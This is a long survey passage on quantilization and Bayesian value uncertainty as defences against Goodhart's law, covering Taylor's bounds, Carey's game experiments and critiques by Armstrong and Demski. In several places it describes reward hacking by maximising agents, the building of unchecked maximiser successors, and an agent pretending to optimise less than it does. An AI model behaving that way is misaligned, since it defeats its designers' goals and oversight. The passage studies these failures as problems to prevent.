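| Policy | Actions it may take | Expected U | Expected cost | Expected V |
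|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (q = 1) | 1,000 | 500.5 | 10 | 490.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100 | 950.5 | 100 | 850.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 | 995.5 | 1,000 | −4.5 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

The base policy takes the loophole one time in a thousand, so its expected cost is 10. The 0.1-quantilizer takes it one time in a hundred, and the 0.01-quantilizer one time in ten. In each case the expected cost is exactly 10/q, so Taylor's bound can't be made tighter without further assumptions.

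Going from the base policy to q = 0.1 adds 450 to the expected U and 90 to the expected cost. Going on to q = 0.01 adds 45 to U and 900 to the cost, and going from there to the maximiser adds 4.5 to U and 9,000 to the cost. Each step adds less to U and more to the cost, so expected V peaks at about 859, when q is roughly 0.14.

The gains fall off evenly because the scores are evenly spaced. If a few actions were far better than the rest, a smaller q would bring a larger gain. The cost reaches the limit only because the loophole is at the top of the ranking. If the proxy had ranked it 500th, neither quantilizer would take it. If the harm were instead spread over the ten highest-scoring actions, at a cost of 1,000 each, the base policy's expected cost would still be 10, but the 0.01-quantilizer and the maximiser would both have an expected cost of 1,000.

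### An adversary with a limited budget

In January 2016 Taylor reached the same rule from a different starting point, one that relates the rule directly to Goodhart's law. This time, all the designers know about V is that U approximates it fairly well in ordinary cases, meaning that the absolute difference between U and V, averaged over the base policy, is at most some number k. Taylor imagined an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst V within this limit. The agent can also do nothing, which is worth zero.

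The adversary has no reason to make V higher than U anywhere, since this would help the agent and use up some of the permitted error. The gap U − V is then a non-negative cost whose average under the base policy is at most k. To do the most damage, the adversary puts the whole gap on the action with the highest density ratio. If this action has base probability P(a*), the gap there can be as large as k/P(a*), and the agent's expected loss is k times the density ratio. The agent can therefore guarantee itself

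expected U − k × (highest density ratio).

The optimality theorem shows that a q-quantilizer has the highest expected U for any given limit 1/q on the density ratio. The best policy is therefore a quantilizer with the q that maximizes expected U − k/q. If that maximum is negative, the agent should do nothing.

In the thousand-action example, k is 10 because U is wrong by 10,000 in one case out of a thousand. An agent that knew only k, but not where the loophole was, would choose a q of about 0.14. This is also the best choice in fact, because the example puts the error where the adversary would. If k were 1, the agent could lower q to about 0.045 and guarantee itself about 956. If k were 500, it could do no better than copy the base policy, and if k were above 500.5, it should not act. An advantage of this derivation is that q depends on how good the proxy is, whereas in the first derivation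 the designers had to decide how much extra cost to tolerate.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) suggested getting k from data using a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases of the kind it was trained on. Machine learning researchers can estimate this limit by testing the model on examples held back from training. Gillen showed that if the limit applies to the average distance between U and V, as in Taylor's version, the best policy is always a quantilizer. In Gillen's own version, the agent is uncertain about V, and the limit applies to how badly its estimates fit the true values. The best policy then sometimes also avoids the very top of the ranking, because the estimates there are too unreliable.

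All this assumes the worst about the errors in U. Designers who knew the exact distribution of those errors could instead work out which percentile has the highest expected V and always take the action there. But designers will rarely know the distribution well, and small mistakes about it can greatly change which percentile looks best.

Carey tested a weaker assumption about the base policy. Taylor limited the average size of the error, so a large hidden benefit in one action could not offset a large hidden harm in another. Carey allowed this offsetting and required only that, on average under the base policy, hidden harms exceed hidden benefits by at most k. If no action has a hidden benefit, the quantilizer's guarantee is the same as Taylor's. If hidden benefits can be as large as b, the guarantee is lower by b(1 − q)/q.

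Suppose that each of the 999 harmless actions has a hidden benefit of 5. The loophole could then do 14,995 of harm and the base policy would still lose only 10 on average. A 0.1-quantilizer would lose 145 instead of 100, because it keeps the loophole and drops most of the actions that made up for it. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and only an exact copy of the base policy does. If benefits are unlimited but harms are not, either the maximiser or the exact copy has the best guarantee. The case for quantilizing therefore depends on U leaving out large possible harms but few large possible benefits.

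### Which kind of Goodhart failure it prevents

Taylor assumes that U is roughly right for actions the base policy usually takes but allows it to be wildly wrong elsewhere, as in extremal Goodhart. Suppose people would fill space with microscopic smiley faces once in a trillion times. A 0.01-quantilizer would then do so at most once in ten billion times, even if that plan had the highest smile count. MIRI gives the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, which the proxy rewards but hardly anyone trying to cure cancer would do.

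Quantilization is less suited to regressional Goodhart, where the highest-scoring option is still the best one and a quantilizer gives up value without any benefit. Quantilizers also may not be safe from real adversaries, even though Taylor's proof uses an imaginary one, because the proof compares two policies under the same cost function. Someone who attacks only when a machine makes the decisions changes the costs between the two policies, so a low expected cost under human control is no evidence that the expected cost will be low under the machine.

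### Why a quantilizer need not build a maximiser

In Arbital's *Other-izing*, a satisficer approves of becoming a maximiser because its only test is whether a plan passes the threshold. For a quantilizer, building a maximiser is one action among many, and is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. If the people behind the base policy would build a maximiser once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in ten thousand. As MIRI puts it, maximising may be a good way to satisfice but "is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize". *Mild optimization* makes the same point with Taylor's adversary. A powerful successor would steer the world towards one narrow outcome, which the adversary could make terrible, so a quantilizer does better to leave a range of good outcomes open.

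This is a limit on the probability, though, not a ban. Building a maximiser would probably score well enough on U to be in the top fraction, so its probability would rise by the full factor of 1/q. If people often solve hard problems by building powerful optimisers, the quantilizer may well do it too. Gillen accepts that quantilizers "aren't always reflectively stable", and suggests penalising plans that give the agent much more power than a quantilizer should have. A commenter replied that they can be stable and mentioned work by Alex Appel that was not yet public. On Taylor's theorem alone, the strength of the protection depends on how rarely the trusted people behind the base policy would build a maximiser.

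## Where quantilization breaks down, and how it was tested

Taylor's proof is short and sound, so critics of quantilization have mostly criticized its assumptions. The theorem requires a base policy with a low expected cost, and it covers only a single choice. It is useful in practice only if good actions are common enough to turn up in a random draw, and only while the agent keeps quantilizing.

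### Where a safe base policy comes from

Since a quantilizer can do up to 1/q times as much expected harm as its base policy, someone has to supply a base policy with low expected harm and know roughly how low it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, asks where such trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen proposed using a model that imitates people, or at least a distribution of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate. A uniform distribution over all possible plans would work badly because useful plans are so rare in it that the agent would have to choose from a tiny top-scoring fraction, and the proxy would need to be extremely reliable.

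Taylor also worried about the distant effects of ordinary human actions. Nobody foresees these effects, and most of them may be very good or very bad. The base policy would then have a high expected cost, offset by an equally high expected benefit, and a quantilizer might keep most of the cost but not the benefit.

Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm is 500. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the theorem limits expected harm to 50,000, which rules out nothing, because no action does more than 1,000 units of harm. The agent wouldn't necessarily do badly, since if U is unrelated to the distant effects, the actions in the top fraction should have good and bad ones in the usual proportions. But if high scores happen to go with bad distant effects, the theorem gives no protection.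 Taylor left open how serious this is in practice. Carey thought unlimited hidden benefits and harms were the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous agent, in which case only exact imitation has a guarantee.

### More than one choice

Taylor illustrated repeated quantilization with an agent that plays two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that amount. The base policy names numbers at random. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125, both of its numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the two games as one decision with the same q, it picks at random from the top eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

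Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base policy picks such a pair one time in 64. The agent that treats the games separately does so every time, so its expected harm is 64 times as high. The agent that treats them as a pair does so one time in eight, which is 8 times the base rate and the most the theorem allows. Its average score is lower, though, at about 1.67 instead of 1.88. The difference in harm grows quickly with more games, because quantilizing n choices separately can multiply the expected harm by (1/q)ⁿ, which is ten billion for ten choices at q = 0.1.

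An extra assumption would repair the guarantee. If the cost of a series of choices is the sum of a separate cost for each choice, then quantilizing them separately multiplies the total by at most 1/q. Taylor thought this assumption dangerous and invented a stock-trading AI to show why. Every minute the AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base policy decides by tossing a coin. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Suppose the AI's trades spell out the source code of a hostile superintelligence. The base policy would have made each trade with a probability of one half, so someone who assumed additive costs would conclude that this AI was at most twice as costly as the coin. Yet the coin would produce that file with a probability of only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Taylor didn't expect separate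 quantilization to produce the file, but she argued that the assumption fails to rule out an agent that does.

In April 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, a frequent author on the forums, extended the additive case to decisions that affect one another. She used a finite *Markov decision process*, a model in which the world is always in one of finitely many states and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Hidden harm attaches to states, and the harm of a whole history is the sum over the states visited, with later ones counting for less. If the base policy's average hidden harm is at most k, the agent should choose the policy that maximises

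expected U − k × (highest ratio, over all states, of the agent's time there to the base policy's time there).

This is Taylor's formula for an adversary with a limited budget, with states in place of actions. The solution is no longer a draw from a top fraction, because an agent can't visit states in whatever proportions it likes. With the usual discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the agent can still choose each action from the current state alone, though it may have to randomize. Kosoy gave an algorithm that approximates the best policy in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) then showed how to find the best policy exactly.

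Quantilizing is thus not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization when the agent has a complete model of a small world. But the world in the trading example is not small. Counting the file as part of the state makes the harm additive, but it also creates at least 2^1,000,000 states, which is too many for an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states to be practical.

Gillen proposed to avoid the additive assumption by quantilizing whole plans but drawing them one action at a time, each conditional on the actions already drawn. If the later probabilities correctly account for the earlier choices, the result is the same as drawing the whole plan at once. A reader pointed out that a plan made of individually likely actions may be very unlikely as a whole, and doubted that an agent could often split the distribution over plans exactly into steps. Gillen thought designers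 could build such a planner by hand for low and medium levels of optimization, but might have to train one for anything stronger.

### When good actions are rare

Replacing the base policy with a q-quantilizer can raise the expected cost by up to k(1/q − 1), so the quantilizer has the better guarantee only if it raises U by more than that. With k = 10 and q = 0.1, U has to rise by more than 90. Carey concluded in early 2019 that the method is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are much better than average. If U varies little between actions, the agent should imitate the base policy.

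Carey also listed the conditions a task must meet for quantilization to be suitable. Doing slightly better than a human demonstrator must be enough. People must have expressed everything important either in U or in their demonstrations, and the agent must not make huge unforeseen benefits rarer. He considered it an open question whether any realistic and important task met them all.

Armstrong warned that if the cut-off q is too large, the agent mostly picks mediocre actions, and if it is too small, all the remaining actions may be harmful. He suggested choosing instead among all actions that score within some percentage of the maximum, which avoids mediocrity but makes it more likely that all the remaining actions are harmful. He also suggested arranging the task so that safe solutions exist. For example, an AI meant to make one paperclip could have steel, basic machinery for melting and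 stretching it, and mechanical arms within reach, with U capped at one paperclip. If one safe plan scores well, many similar plans probably do too. This depends on the designers being right that a safe plan exists, which is plausible for a paperclip.

When q is too small for sampling, nobody knows a search method that is tractable in general. A commenter on Taylor's first post suggested weakening the guarantee to cover only cost functions that a machine could learn. Designers could then train the agent and an opposing cost function against each other. The guarantee would no longer cover harms too complicated for the opponent to learn.

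Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how common good options have to be for quantilization to work. Their agent moves among N states, each with a true reward V and an observed reward U, where V is between 0 and 1. U and V differ in at most m states, which are called *corrupt*. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. If nothing limits the corruption, no agent can get its worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible agent.

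Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful: for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. An agent that maximises U can still do about as badly as possible, and so can one that tries to infer V from U by Bayesian reasoning. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify. In the worst case m of these are corrupt and worthless, so the agent's expected V is at least

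δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best choice of δ is 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees the agent at least (1 − √(m/N))² out of a possible 1. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94.

An agent's results depend on whether it randomises over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and ninety-nine lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that uses standard methods to add randomness to its actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while an agent that chooses evenly between the two states will reach the good one half the time. In Taylor's terms, Everitt and colleagues used a base policy that is uniform over states rather than over actions.

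They also defined an agent for worlds where it can't stay in one place, but its guarantee is much weaker because the agent may spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states. They considered this version impractical because of the data and computation it needs.

A simple experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the softmax version picks actions more randomly. The table shows the average true reward, with a calculated row for an agent that chose evenly between the corrupt tile and the goal tiles.

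| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents did far better than the others and roughly as well as they would have by choosing evenly among the tiles their thresholds admitted. With one goal tile, two of the three did far worse than an even choice would. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and admit exactly the same tiles, so the agents can't have been choosing evenly. An agent that settled on the corrupt tile also stayed there, a risk that the average obscures.

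Everitt and colleagues also discussed a real case, a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they speculated that a quantilizing agent could have accepted the lower score and chosen from a large range of winning strategies.

### Twenty bits of selection

In November 2021 a contributor to LessWrong argued that quantilizing is no safer than letting a maximiser produce only a very short output. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well at any goal as a maximiser whose strategy must fit in n bits, give or take a constant. A q of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, and one in a billion to about 30.

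The argument works in both directions. There are only about 2ⁿ strategies of n bits, so if the base policy favours strategies with short descriptions, the best of them has a base probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well. Conversely, if a fixed pseudo-random program draws a long list of strategies from the base policy, about one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top fraction. The maximiser can therefore specify a good strategy by its position in the list, which takes about n bits. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and were not satisfied with the idea, so the contributor considered quantilizers a failure.

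This conclusion goes too far. The equivalence concerns how well the two agents score on U, and it assumes a base policy that ranges over all strategies. Taylor's guarantee depends on the base policy having a low expected cost, and the argument doesn't include that condition. Twenty bits of selection are much less dangerous when applied to a million plans that careful people might have made than when applied to arbitrary programs. The argument does give a reason not to quantilize over a uniform distribution, and not to treat a modest q as safe in itself.

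Another forum commenter, who considered quantilization a dead end, objected that danger comes from conflicting goals rather than extremes. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still find that the surest way to get them is to eliminate the people who could stop it. For a quantilizer, the risk again depends on how often people with the same task would do that.

### Keeping the rule

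A method of making decisions *tiles* if an agent that uses it will build successors that use it too. *Embedded Agency* suggests that quantilization may not tile, because a quantilizer has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds another agent. Taylor's theorem limits how often a quantilizer will build a maximiser, but doesn't give it a motive to build another quantilizer. Small relaxations also compound. If a 0.1-quantilizer's behaviour becomes the base policy for a second 0.1-quantilizer with the same U, the second is a 0.01-quantilizer relative to the original people. Abram Demski later took up self-improvement with "recursive quantilizers", part of a proposal for learning values.

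An agent trained to quantilize might not do so, and could pretend to be optimizing less strongly than it is. Gillen listed this among the most important problems with his own scheme.

The people in charge may also abandon the rule. *Embedded Agency* compares the level of risk to a knob that seems to improve performance as people turn it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the earlier example with a thousand actions, someone encouraged by the rise in V at q = 0.1 might well lower q to 0.01, where V is negative. A reader raised the same point with Gillen, who replied that people would be less tempted to change q if designers calculated it from the proxy's reliability instead of choosing it by hand. He admitted that his version would still limit an agent's abilities in ways that people would be tempted to bypass.

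### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilization on human demonstrations in three simulated games. In each, he gave the agents a flawed score U and judged them by another score, V.

- In *Mountain Car*, a car has to get out of a valley between two hills. V falls by one at every time step until the car reaches the finish, and U is how far to the right the car is. Carey collected 901 demonstrations by playing the game by hand.
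- In *Hopper*, a jointed robot has to move forward without falling. V rewards staying up and covering distance, and U is the average forward lean. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours.
- In *Video Pinball*, U is the ordinary game score. V subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between the upper-right bumpers, a known trick for scoring without really playing. Carey took 380 demonstrations from an existing collection of Atari games.

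To make a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by U, kept the top fraction q and trained a small neural network to imitate them. He used several values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. For comparison, he trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximise U.

In all three games, the maximisers exploited a loophole in the proxy U, scoring high on U but low on the true objective V. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers scored higher than the maximisers on V in every game.

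Quantilization compared much less favourably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, because the people who leaned furthest forward had also played better. Larger values of q made little difference there. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true when the baselines are the maximisers, but true for imitation only in Hopper.

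The results also differ from what the theory predicts. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where Taylor's guarantee applies, since the bumper penalty can only lower V relative to U. Carey expected quantilization to do best there, but it did best in Hopper. He pointed out that his agents had only samples from the base policy and that the networks only approximated the quantilizer. The top 1% of the demonstrations amounts to only about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network trained on four games may lose more through poor imitation than it gains from better examples. The experiments support the claim that staying close to human behaviour prevents crude exploits, but they give little evidence that selecting among human examples improves on copying them all.

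Carey also found that researchers outside the forums had come up with the same method. In 2017 Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch used it for planning with a learned model of the world, where the proxy is the model's prediction of how well a plan will go.

### Soft optimization and the years after 2023

Gillen's proposal to calculate q from data depends on how tightly designers can limit the estimated error. He cited a program that reads handwritten digits, for which the theoretical upper limit on error was about 16% and the true error was about 1.8%. Overstating the error makes the agent too cautious. In the thousand-action example, a designer who took k to be 90 when it was really 10 would choose a q of about 0.42 instead of 0.14, and expected V would drop from about 859 to 765. Testing on held-back examples can give a tighter limit, but neither method reveals much about situations that never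 occur under the base policy, or about outcomes that people can't evaluate.

One reader commented that almost any way of restraining a policy, including the KL penalty used on language models, is optimal against some set of possible errors in U. On this view, the optimality theorem alone doesn't give designers a reason to prefer quantilization, and they have to ask which set of errors is realistic.

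Gillen announced a project on the subject at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. *AISC team report*, from June 2023, says that the 2023 team set out to study variations of the quantilizer but spent most of its time on the foundations. The team concluded that an agent with correct beliefs about the errors in U does not need soft optimization, because it can maximise the expected V given what it observes.

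In one of their examples, each action's score has its own level of noise, which the agent can't see. A moderately high score then suggests a high V, but an extremely high one is probably noise, so the expected V rises with the score at first and then falls back towards the average. An agent that knows this will choose a moderate score without needing a rule to do so. But if its beliefs about the noise are wrong, its calculated expectation becomes a new proxy, and maximising that brings Goodhart's law back. Soft optimization therefore has a narrower purpose, which is to protect against mistaken beliefs about the proxy. The team was still working on empirical tests when it published the report.

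LessWrong's page on quantilization lists nineteen posts from 2015 to June 2025. Only five are from after 2023, and none of these has quantilizers in its title. Two belong to the series on aspiration-based designs, which Heitzig presented as a complement to quantilization that avoids utility functions. Academic papers such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) still cite Taylor's paper.

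In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers considered quantilizers and satisficers for the company's own safety plans but did not expect them to be worthwhile. They argued that both restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, which would significantly reduce performance. Gillen's method partly addresses this by restricting the agent more in unfamiliar situations, where estimates of V are unreliable. But it does not allow much optimization without great certainty about V, and Gillen expected this to limit an agent's abilities strongly until methods of learning human values improve. DeepMind's researchers gave no figure for the loss of performance, and Carey's experiments with small networks are too limited to estimate it for a modern system.

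## Making the agent uncertain about human values

A quantilizer limits the harm from a bad proxy by searching less hard, which also makes it less useful. Several forum authors hoped to avoid that loss with an agent that would still maximise expected utility but would treat the proxy U as uncertain evidence about V, what people actually want. If the agent knew how U was likely to be wrong, it might avoid extreme plans without a separate rule against them.

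### Discounting the best estimate

The idea reached the forums through statistics, when Muehlhauser (2011) explained Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse to LessWrong readers in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Because of the curse, the highest estimate among thirty options that are all worth zero is on average about two standard deviations of the noise too high.

To apply the remedy, a decision-maker needs a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the true values before any estimates arrive, and a description of how noisy each estimate is. Bayes' rule combines the two, and the decision-maker ranks the options by the result. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, the rule is

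corrected value = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

A reliable estimate hardly moves, while a noisy one shrinks most of the way back to the prior mean.

One reader illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

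If the chooser's prior is that a box holds 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the corrected value of the box marked 60 is about 49, and the chooser rightly takes the exact box. With a standard deviation of 10, the corrected value is about 54, and the chooser takes the wrong box. The remedy therefore depends on the quality of the prior. Another reader wondered what prior to use for such questions, and a third objected that the corrected figures are also estimates, open to the same problem.

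### A robot among unknown objects

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) applied the idea to an AI's goals and pointed out how an AI differs from an employee. A company pays its managers by share price because it has to check on them, and a vaguer goal would give them more room to cheat. An AI has no interests apart from the goal its designers give it, so they can give it their best guess at V along with all their doubts about it.

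His example is a robot on a grid that loses one point for every turn before it reaches a flag. With only that goal, it runs over a baby on the way. If the designers add a penalty of 100 for running over the baby, it goes around the baby and crushes some vases. A penalty for vases would shift the damage to the next thing nobody had listed, which is the "closest unblocked strategy" of the title.

Armstrong would instead tell the robot that the baby is one example of the things people value. The robot now faces six types of object of unknown value. From other objects that people have labelled, it estimates that people value about one in six, and that each of these matters a tenth as much as the baby. The best route takes nine penalised turns and crosses two unknown objects, so its expected score is

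−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.33.

The designers may also be overconfident. Suppose people would say in hindsight that they value one object in three. The designers first tell the robot one in twelve, then one in nine after it crushes too many things, and finally one in six after many reminders that they always guess too low. The robot can see that each correction fell short and go straight to one in three. At that rate, the route across two objects is worth only about −15.7. Sparing an object is now worth a detour of up to 3.3 turns instead of 1.7, so the robot takes a longer route that crosses only one.

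Here the robot has only one unknown number to learn and receives repeated corrections to it. Real preferences are uncertain in many more ways. People might want at least one object of each type and not care about the rest, or value some objects only in pairs. The agent would need a model rich enough to include preferences that nobody has put into words. Armstrong thought it quite possible that some human uncertainty about V could not fit into any such model, but he maintained that if designers accounted for all of it, no Goodhart problem would remain.

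Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forums, asked how the robot would find an error that its designers had expressed no doubt about. Suppose they tell it that a certain kind of computation has a value of exactly zero, when it is actually terrible. If the robot assigns that claim a probability of 1, updating by Bayes' rule will never change its mind. Armstrong answered that this part of the proposal was "more aspirational" and underdeveloped. He said his main point was that Goodhart's law can be defeated in some circumstances.

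### Knowing only that Goodhart's law exists

In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong asked what an agent would gain from knowing only that maximising U is bad for V. Let W be the difference V − U, and suppose the agent considers every possible W as likely as −W. The average W is then zero, so the agent's expectation of V is U, and it maximises U as if it had no doubts.

Now suppose the agent also knows that some default policy π₀, such as doing nothing, is better for V than π_U, the policy that maximises U:

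E(V | π₀) > E(V | π_U).

Replacing V with U + W and rearranging gives

E(W | π₀) − E(W | π_U) > C, where C = E(U | π_U) − E(U | π₀).

C can't be negative, because no policy has a higher expected U than π_U. If W meets this condition, −W fails it, because −W makes the left side negative. The condition therefore rules out candidates with at least half of the total probability. The average of the remaining candidates also meets it, so the agent now expects the default to be better than π_U and will not simply maximise U.

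Armstrong's example is a factory where U counts straight pieces of metal and V counts real nails. The mirror image of V is 2U − V, which grows faster than U as the factory fills the world with scrap. No owner would want to maximise 2U − V, so an agent that considers it as likely as V to be the owner's true goal is missing something people know. Armstrong later argued in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that anyone who expects trouble from Goodhart's law must already know something special about human values, since other utility functions would increase under the same optimisation.

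One reader objected that the inequality compares only two policies. As the reply put it, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". Suppose U is 0 for the default, 10 for π_U and 9.9 for a third policy, and that W is equally likely to be +6 or −6, independently for each. The inequality then holds only if W is +6 for the default and −6 for π_U. The agent's corrected estimates of V are 6 for the default, 4 for π_U and 9.9 for the third policy, so it rejects π_U but chooses the third policy, which may be nearly as extreme.

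Knowing the general form of V may not help much either. In another reader's example, V is x + 2y, U is x, and x and y draw on a shared pool that limits their sum to 20. Someone who starts at x = 2 and y = 10 has a V of 22. Raising x to 10 increases V to 30, but each further unit of x displaces a unit of y, so V falls to 20 by the time x reaches 20. An agent that knew V was a weighted sum with one missing term still couldn't tell when to stop without knowing how much y matters and how much of the pool was left.

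### When ignoring a possible goal is optimal

Some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is the best an uncertain agent can do. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) described a robot that starts in the middle of three squares. The value function V gives one point for each turn spent on only one of the outer squares. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left square and 49.9% to the right, and it will never learn more, so it goes left and stays there forever.

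A tiny difference in probability has made the right square irrelevant. Yet someone who wanted the robot on the right would have accepted this rule before knowing which side would have the higher probability. Under the rule, that person has an even chance of getting every turn, whereas a robot that kept walking back and forth would spend only one turn in four on each side.

Armstrong concluded that people fear such outcomes because they know things about V that the example leaves out. He listed four conditions under which they need not worry unduly:

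- The agent maximises the probability-weighted average of all the candidates for V, not just the likeliest one.
- The real V is among the candidates, and its probability is not too low. A preference for simple candidates would break this condition if V is complicated.
- The candidates are on comparable scales. Otherwise the agent will put most of its effort into whichever one can reach the largest numbers.
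- If more of something good is worth less and less, the candidates reflect this.

Even very mild diminishing returns change the robot's behaviour. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). As long as the robot gives each side some probability and discounts the future, it will keep returning to both sides forever. If the probabilities are 50.1% and 49.9%, the right square becomes more attractive almost at once. With 90% and 10%, this takes about 3,000 turns, using natural logarithms and ignoring the walk.

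The outcome also depends on whether the candidates conflict. Armstrong added a square worth 0.7 under the left-hand candidate and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected value is about 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the plain left square, so the robot chooses the compromise. If the added square is instead worth 1.5 under the left-hand candidate and −0.1 under the right-hand one, its expected value is about 0.70. The robot still goes there, even though the square has negative value under the less likely candidate.

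Armstrong thought the hardest condition to ensure was that V is among the candidates and has a fair probability. Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out that the robot cannot learn anything about V. He thought that when an agent can gather information, doing so is almost always better than settling on the most likely candidate, or the current average of the candidates, and optimising that.

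### A mixture of wrong goals

Abram Demski of MIRI once believed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, the kind that comes from noise. He withdrew that view in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019), in reply to Armstrong's grid world. If a nearly correct utility function is unsafe to optimise hard, he asked, why should a weighted average of many such functions be safe, when the average is itself only nearly correct? The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he saw no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimisation.

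Supporters of averaging over the candidate value functions hoped it would make the agent avoid outcomes that are terrible under any plausible candidate. Demski replied that this incentive is weak. Suppose every candidate runs from 0 to 1 and the true value function, V, has weight w. Reducing V from 1 to 0 lowers the average by w, and the other candidates together can raise it by at most 1 − w. The agent can't increase the average by sacrificing V in this way if w is above one half, but it can if w is lower. With w at 0.4, an outcome that scores 1 on V and 0 on all the other candidates averages 0.4, while an outcome that scores 0 on V and 1 on the others averages 0.6.

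He gave the example of an agent that is undecided between maximising paperclips and maximising staples. It could make a hybrid object that counts as both. But if the hybrid takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip, the agent will make only paperclips, even though there is a 50% chance that people want staples.

In the worst case, the agent satisfies some candidate descriptions of human values and completely fails others. Demski acknowledged that this is harder when the candidates all fit the same evidence about people, because they should then mostly agree. But they agree most about familiar situations. An agent that searches hard will look for unfamiliar ones where most candidates give extremely high scores, which can outweigh the low scores from the rest. One commenter suggested that the agent would first ask people about any plan that scored badly on a plausible candidate.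 Demski answered that asking has downsides too, so a strong optimiser would eventually stop asking and act with whatever uncertainty remained.

#### The true answer has to be on the list

Demski's deeper objection concerns *realizability*, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either a third or two-thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds of the two-thirds hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the agent's confidence keeps swinging between the two hypotheses.

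As *Embedded Agency* emphasises, an AI's hypotheses have to fit inside a machine that is a small part of the world, so it can't expect to hold an exact model of everything around it. There may also be no single utility function that describes human values exactly. Demski and Garrabrant later revised their text accordingly. According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, they removed a claim about Bayes and added that Bayesian estimates may be too hard to compute and may depend on realizability.

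Demski preferred to handle noise with *calibration*, which means an agent's estimates are right on average at every level. If options that the agent rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates of them. A Bayesian agent with no suitable hypothesis may go on making the same mistake however much it observes. But calibration relies on a track record, so it offers little protection against extreme situations that the agent has rarely or never met. Demski thought an agent facing adversaries would probably have to randomise, as a quantilizer does.

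#### Armstrong's answers

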